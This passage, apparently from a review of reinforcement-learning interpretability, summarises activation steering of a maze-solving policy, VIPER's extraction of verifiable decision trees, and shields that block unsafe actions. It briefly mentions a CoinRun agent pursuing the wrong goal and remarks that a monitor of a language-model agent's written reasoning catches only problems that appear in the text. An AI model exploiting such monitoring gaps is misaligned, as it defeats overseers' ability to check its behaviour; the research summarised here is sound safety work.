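In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) tried to control a network after training, without changing its weights. They used one of the maze agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained with the cheese always near the top right corner. In about 5,000 new mazes where the agent had to choose between the cheese and the corner, it reached the cheese 71.4 per cent of the time. A simple statistical model that used three distances, including that from the cheese to the corner, correctly predicted the agent's choice in 82.4 per cent of mazes.

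The researchers examined a layer in the middle of the network that has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid. They identified 11 channels by eye that had high values near the cheese. To test whether the agent used these channels, the researchers replaced the channels' activations with activations from other mazes. If the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, the agent's most likely action at the point of choice changed in 40 per cent of cases. If the cheese was in the same place, it changed in 11 per cent. The channels therefore affected behaviour mainly, but not only, through the position of the cheese.

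Next, they raised a single activation, out of 32,768, in one of these channels. The agent often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure this, they removed the cheese, targeted every square in turn, and calculated the average probability of each correct step towards the target. In 13 × 13 mazes, this probability was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Because these are probabilities per step, an agent at 0.647 would have only about a 1 per cent chance of taking ten correct steps in a row, though it might still reach the target later.

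The edits worked less well in larger mazes and for squares far from the route to the top right corner. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any edit, so the network must have had other ways of tracking cheese. Switching off the 11 channels would therefore not guarantee that the agent ignored the cheese, whereas deleting a linear agent's only cheese feature would.

Mini and colleagues also edited the whole layer at once. They recorded its activations at the start of a maze with the cheese (A₁) and without it (A₀), and added a multiple of the difference at every later step:

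A′ = A + α(A₁ − A₀)

At the starting square A equals A₁, so subtracting the difference A₁ − A₀ (α = −1) gives exactly A₀, as if the cheese were not there. At other squares the match is only approximate, but in 100 mazes the subtraction made the agent much less likely to head for the cheese. Adding the difference (α = 1) had no effect. In a similar edit for the top right corner, adding the difference attracted the agent to the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the agent away.

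This result is a problem for anyone who wants to repair the agent, which sometimes went to the corner instead of the cheese. The two successful edits made it seek the cheese less or the corner more, while the two that should have corrected the fault had no effect.

### Decision trees copied from networks

Another approach is to let a network learn the task and then copy its behaviour into a policy that people or software can check. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, which copies a network's behaviour into a decision tree. VIPER repeatedly plays the game with the current tree, labels each state with the action the network would have taken, and fits a new tree to all the examples collected so far.

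VIPER weights each state by the difference between the values of its best and worst actions, so it samples states more often when a mistake there would matter more. If the ball in Atari Pong is far away and the actions have values of 0.50 and 0.49, the weight is 0.01. If the ball is about to pass the paddle and the values are 0.5 and −0.5, the weight is 1, and VIPER samples that state 100 times as often. With this weighting, a tree of 769 nodes won every point in 50 games of Pong. A standard imitation method without the weighting needed 7,967 nodes to do the same.

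The tree copied a DQN that played from pixels, but it received only measurements of the ball and the agent's own paddle, so it could not use the opponent's paddle even if the DQN did. The opponent's paddle is normally so close to the ball's height that a tree copying a DQN that relied on the opponent's paddle would probably learn to follow the ball.

Software can prove properties of a tree that are very hard to prove of a network. For a toy version of Pong, in which a wall replaces the opponent, VIPER produced a 31-node tree that never missed the ball in 50 test games. But a theorem prover found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle moved back and forth and missed. Bastani and colleagues fixed this by adding one question at the top of the tree or by making the paddle slightly longer. With either change, the prover confirmed in under five seconds that the agent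 could never lose.

The original network did not make this mistake, so copying had introduced it. The network might have had other faults, but Bastani and colleagues had no way to check. A proof about the tree applies only to the tree, so people have to use the tree instead of the network to benefit from the proof.

Such a proof also requires equations for how the environment changes, which Bastani and colleagues had for the toy game but not for Atari Pong. For Atari Pong, they could prove only that small changes to the measurements would not change the tree's action in five particular states, which took about three seconds per state. A specialised tool running the same check on a neural network took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes on four of the states and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

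A second task was to balance a pole on a moving cart. The network and the tree copied from it both earned the maximum reward, which required only that the pole stay up. But neither was stable, meaning they did not reliably bring the pole back to rest. To get a tree that was provably stable near the balance point, the researchers had to copy a controller calculated from the physics of the cart instead of one trained on reward.

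### Blocking unsafe actions

A shield checks each of an agent's actions before it takes effect, without changing the agent's features or policy. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), people write safety rules in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must always or never happen. An algorithm then builds the shield from these rules and a simplified model of the environment. The shield does not depend on how the agent learns, so it works equally well with hand-engineered and learned features. In the paper's experiments, shielded agents performed at least as well as unshielded ones and in most cases learned better.

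The plasma controller could in principle use such a shield. The penalty in simulation for exceeding the maximum coil current discourages the agent from doing so but does not prevent it. Suppose a coil with a limit of 1,000 amps carries 900, and the model predicts that the chosen voltage will add 150. A shield would block that voltage, however highly the agent valued it, but would allow it if the predicted rise were only 50. According to the paper, the method's main drawback is that it needs an approximate model of which actions are unsafe and when.

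Some unsafe actions cause harm only later. In Sokoban, for example, a shield could prevent an irreversible push only if its model included the fact that boxes in corners cannot move. The shield would also need the boxes' positions. If the agent learns from pixels, someone has to supply an object detector for the shield, even though the agent itself doesn't need one.

Shields are less useful when an agent has learned the wrong goal. The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin did nothing unsafe. A designer could add a rule against finishing a level without the coin, but a designer who anticipated that problem could also have moved the coin during training.

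### Results beyond small games

Most of these experiments used Atari games, mazes or toy physics problems. Decision trees are the clearest case of a method that loses its main advantage on harder tasks. For a simulated running robot called the half-cheetah, VIPER's tree earned 96 per cent of the network's reward but needed 9,757 nodes, and Bastani and colleagues did not prove any properties of it. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that software can always list the rules behind a deep tree's action, but people cannot work through the tree themselves. VIPER's trees may be larger than necessary, since *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) found that they do not achieve the best possible balance of size and performance.

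Mini and colleagues cite three studies that steered language models by adding vectors to their activations. These studies show that editing activations can work on much larger networks, but the one-sided results in the maze are a reason to test each edit in both directions. Language-model agents can also write out their reasoning before they act, which lets people monitor it, but a monitor can catch only the problems that appear in the text.

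Restricting an agent's inputs is already common in physical systems. Echchahed and Castro note that people often still choose features by hand in robotics and autonomous driving, and Swift's policy received only an estimate of the drone's state. These systems show that the approach is practical outside games, but they don't show how it compares with using pixels in those settings.

The value of readable inputs depends largely on whether people can list in advance everything the agent will need. For Pong, the ball and the agent's paddle are enough. Echchahed and Castro suggest that a self-driving car needs the positions and speeds of other vehicles, traffic lights, road signs and pedestrians' movements, but can ignore the colour of buildings. If the designers leave out a police officer's hand signals, the car cannot learn to obey them. A car that learns from camera images could discover the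 signals, but it could also learn to brake at a building that stood beside a junction in its training data, and its designers could not correct this by deleting a single feature.
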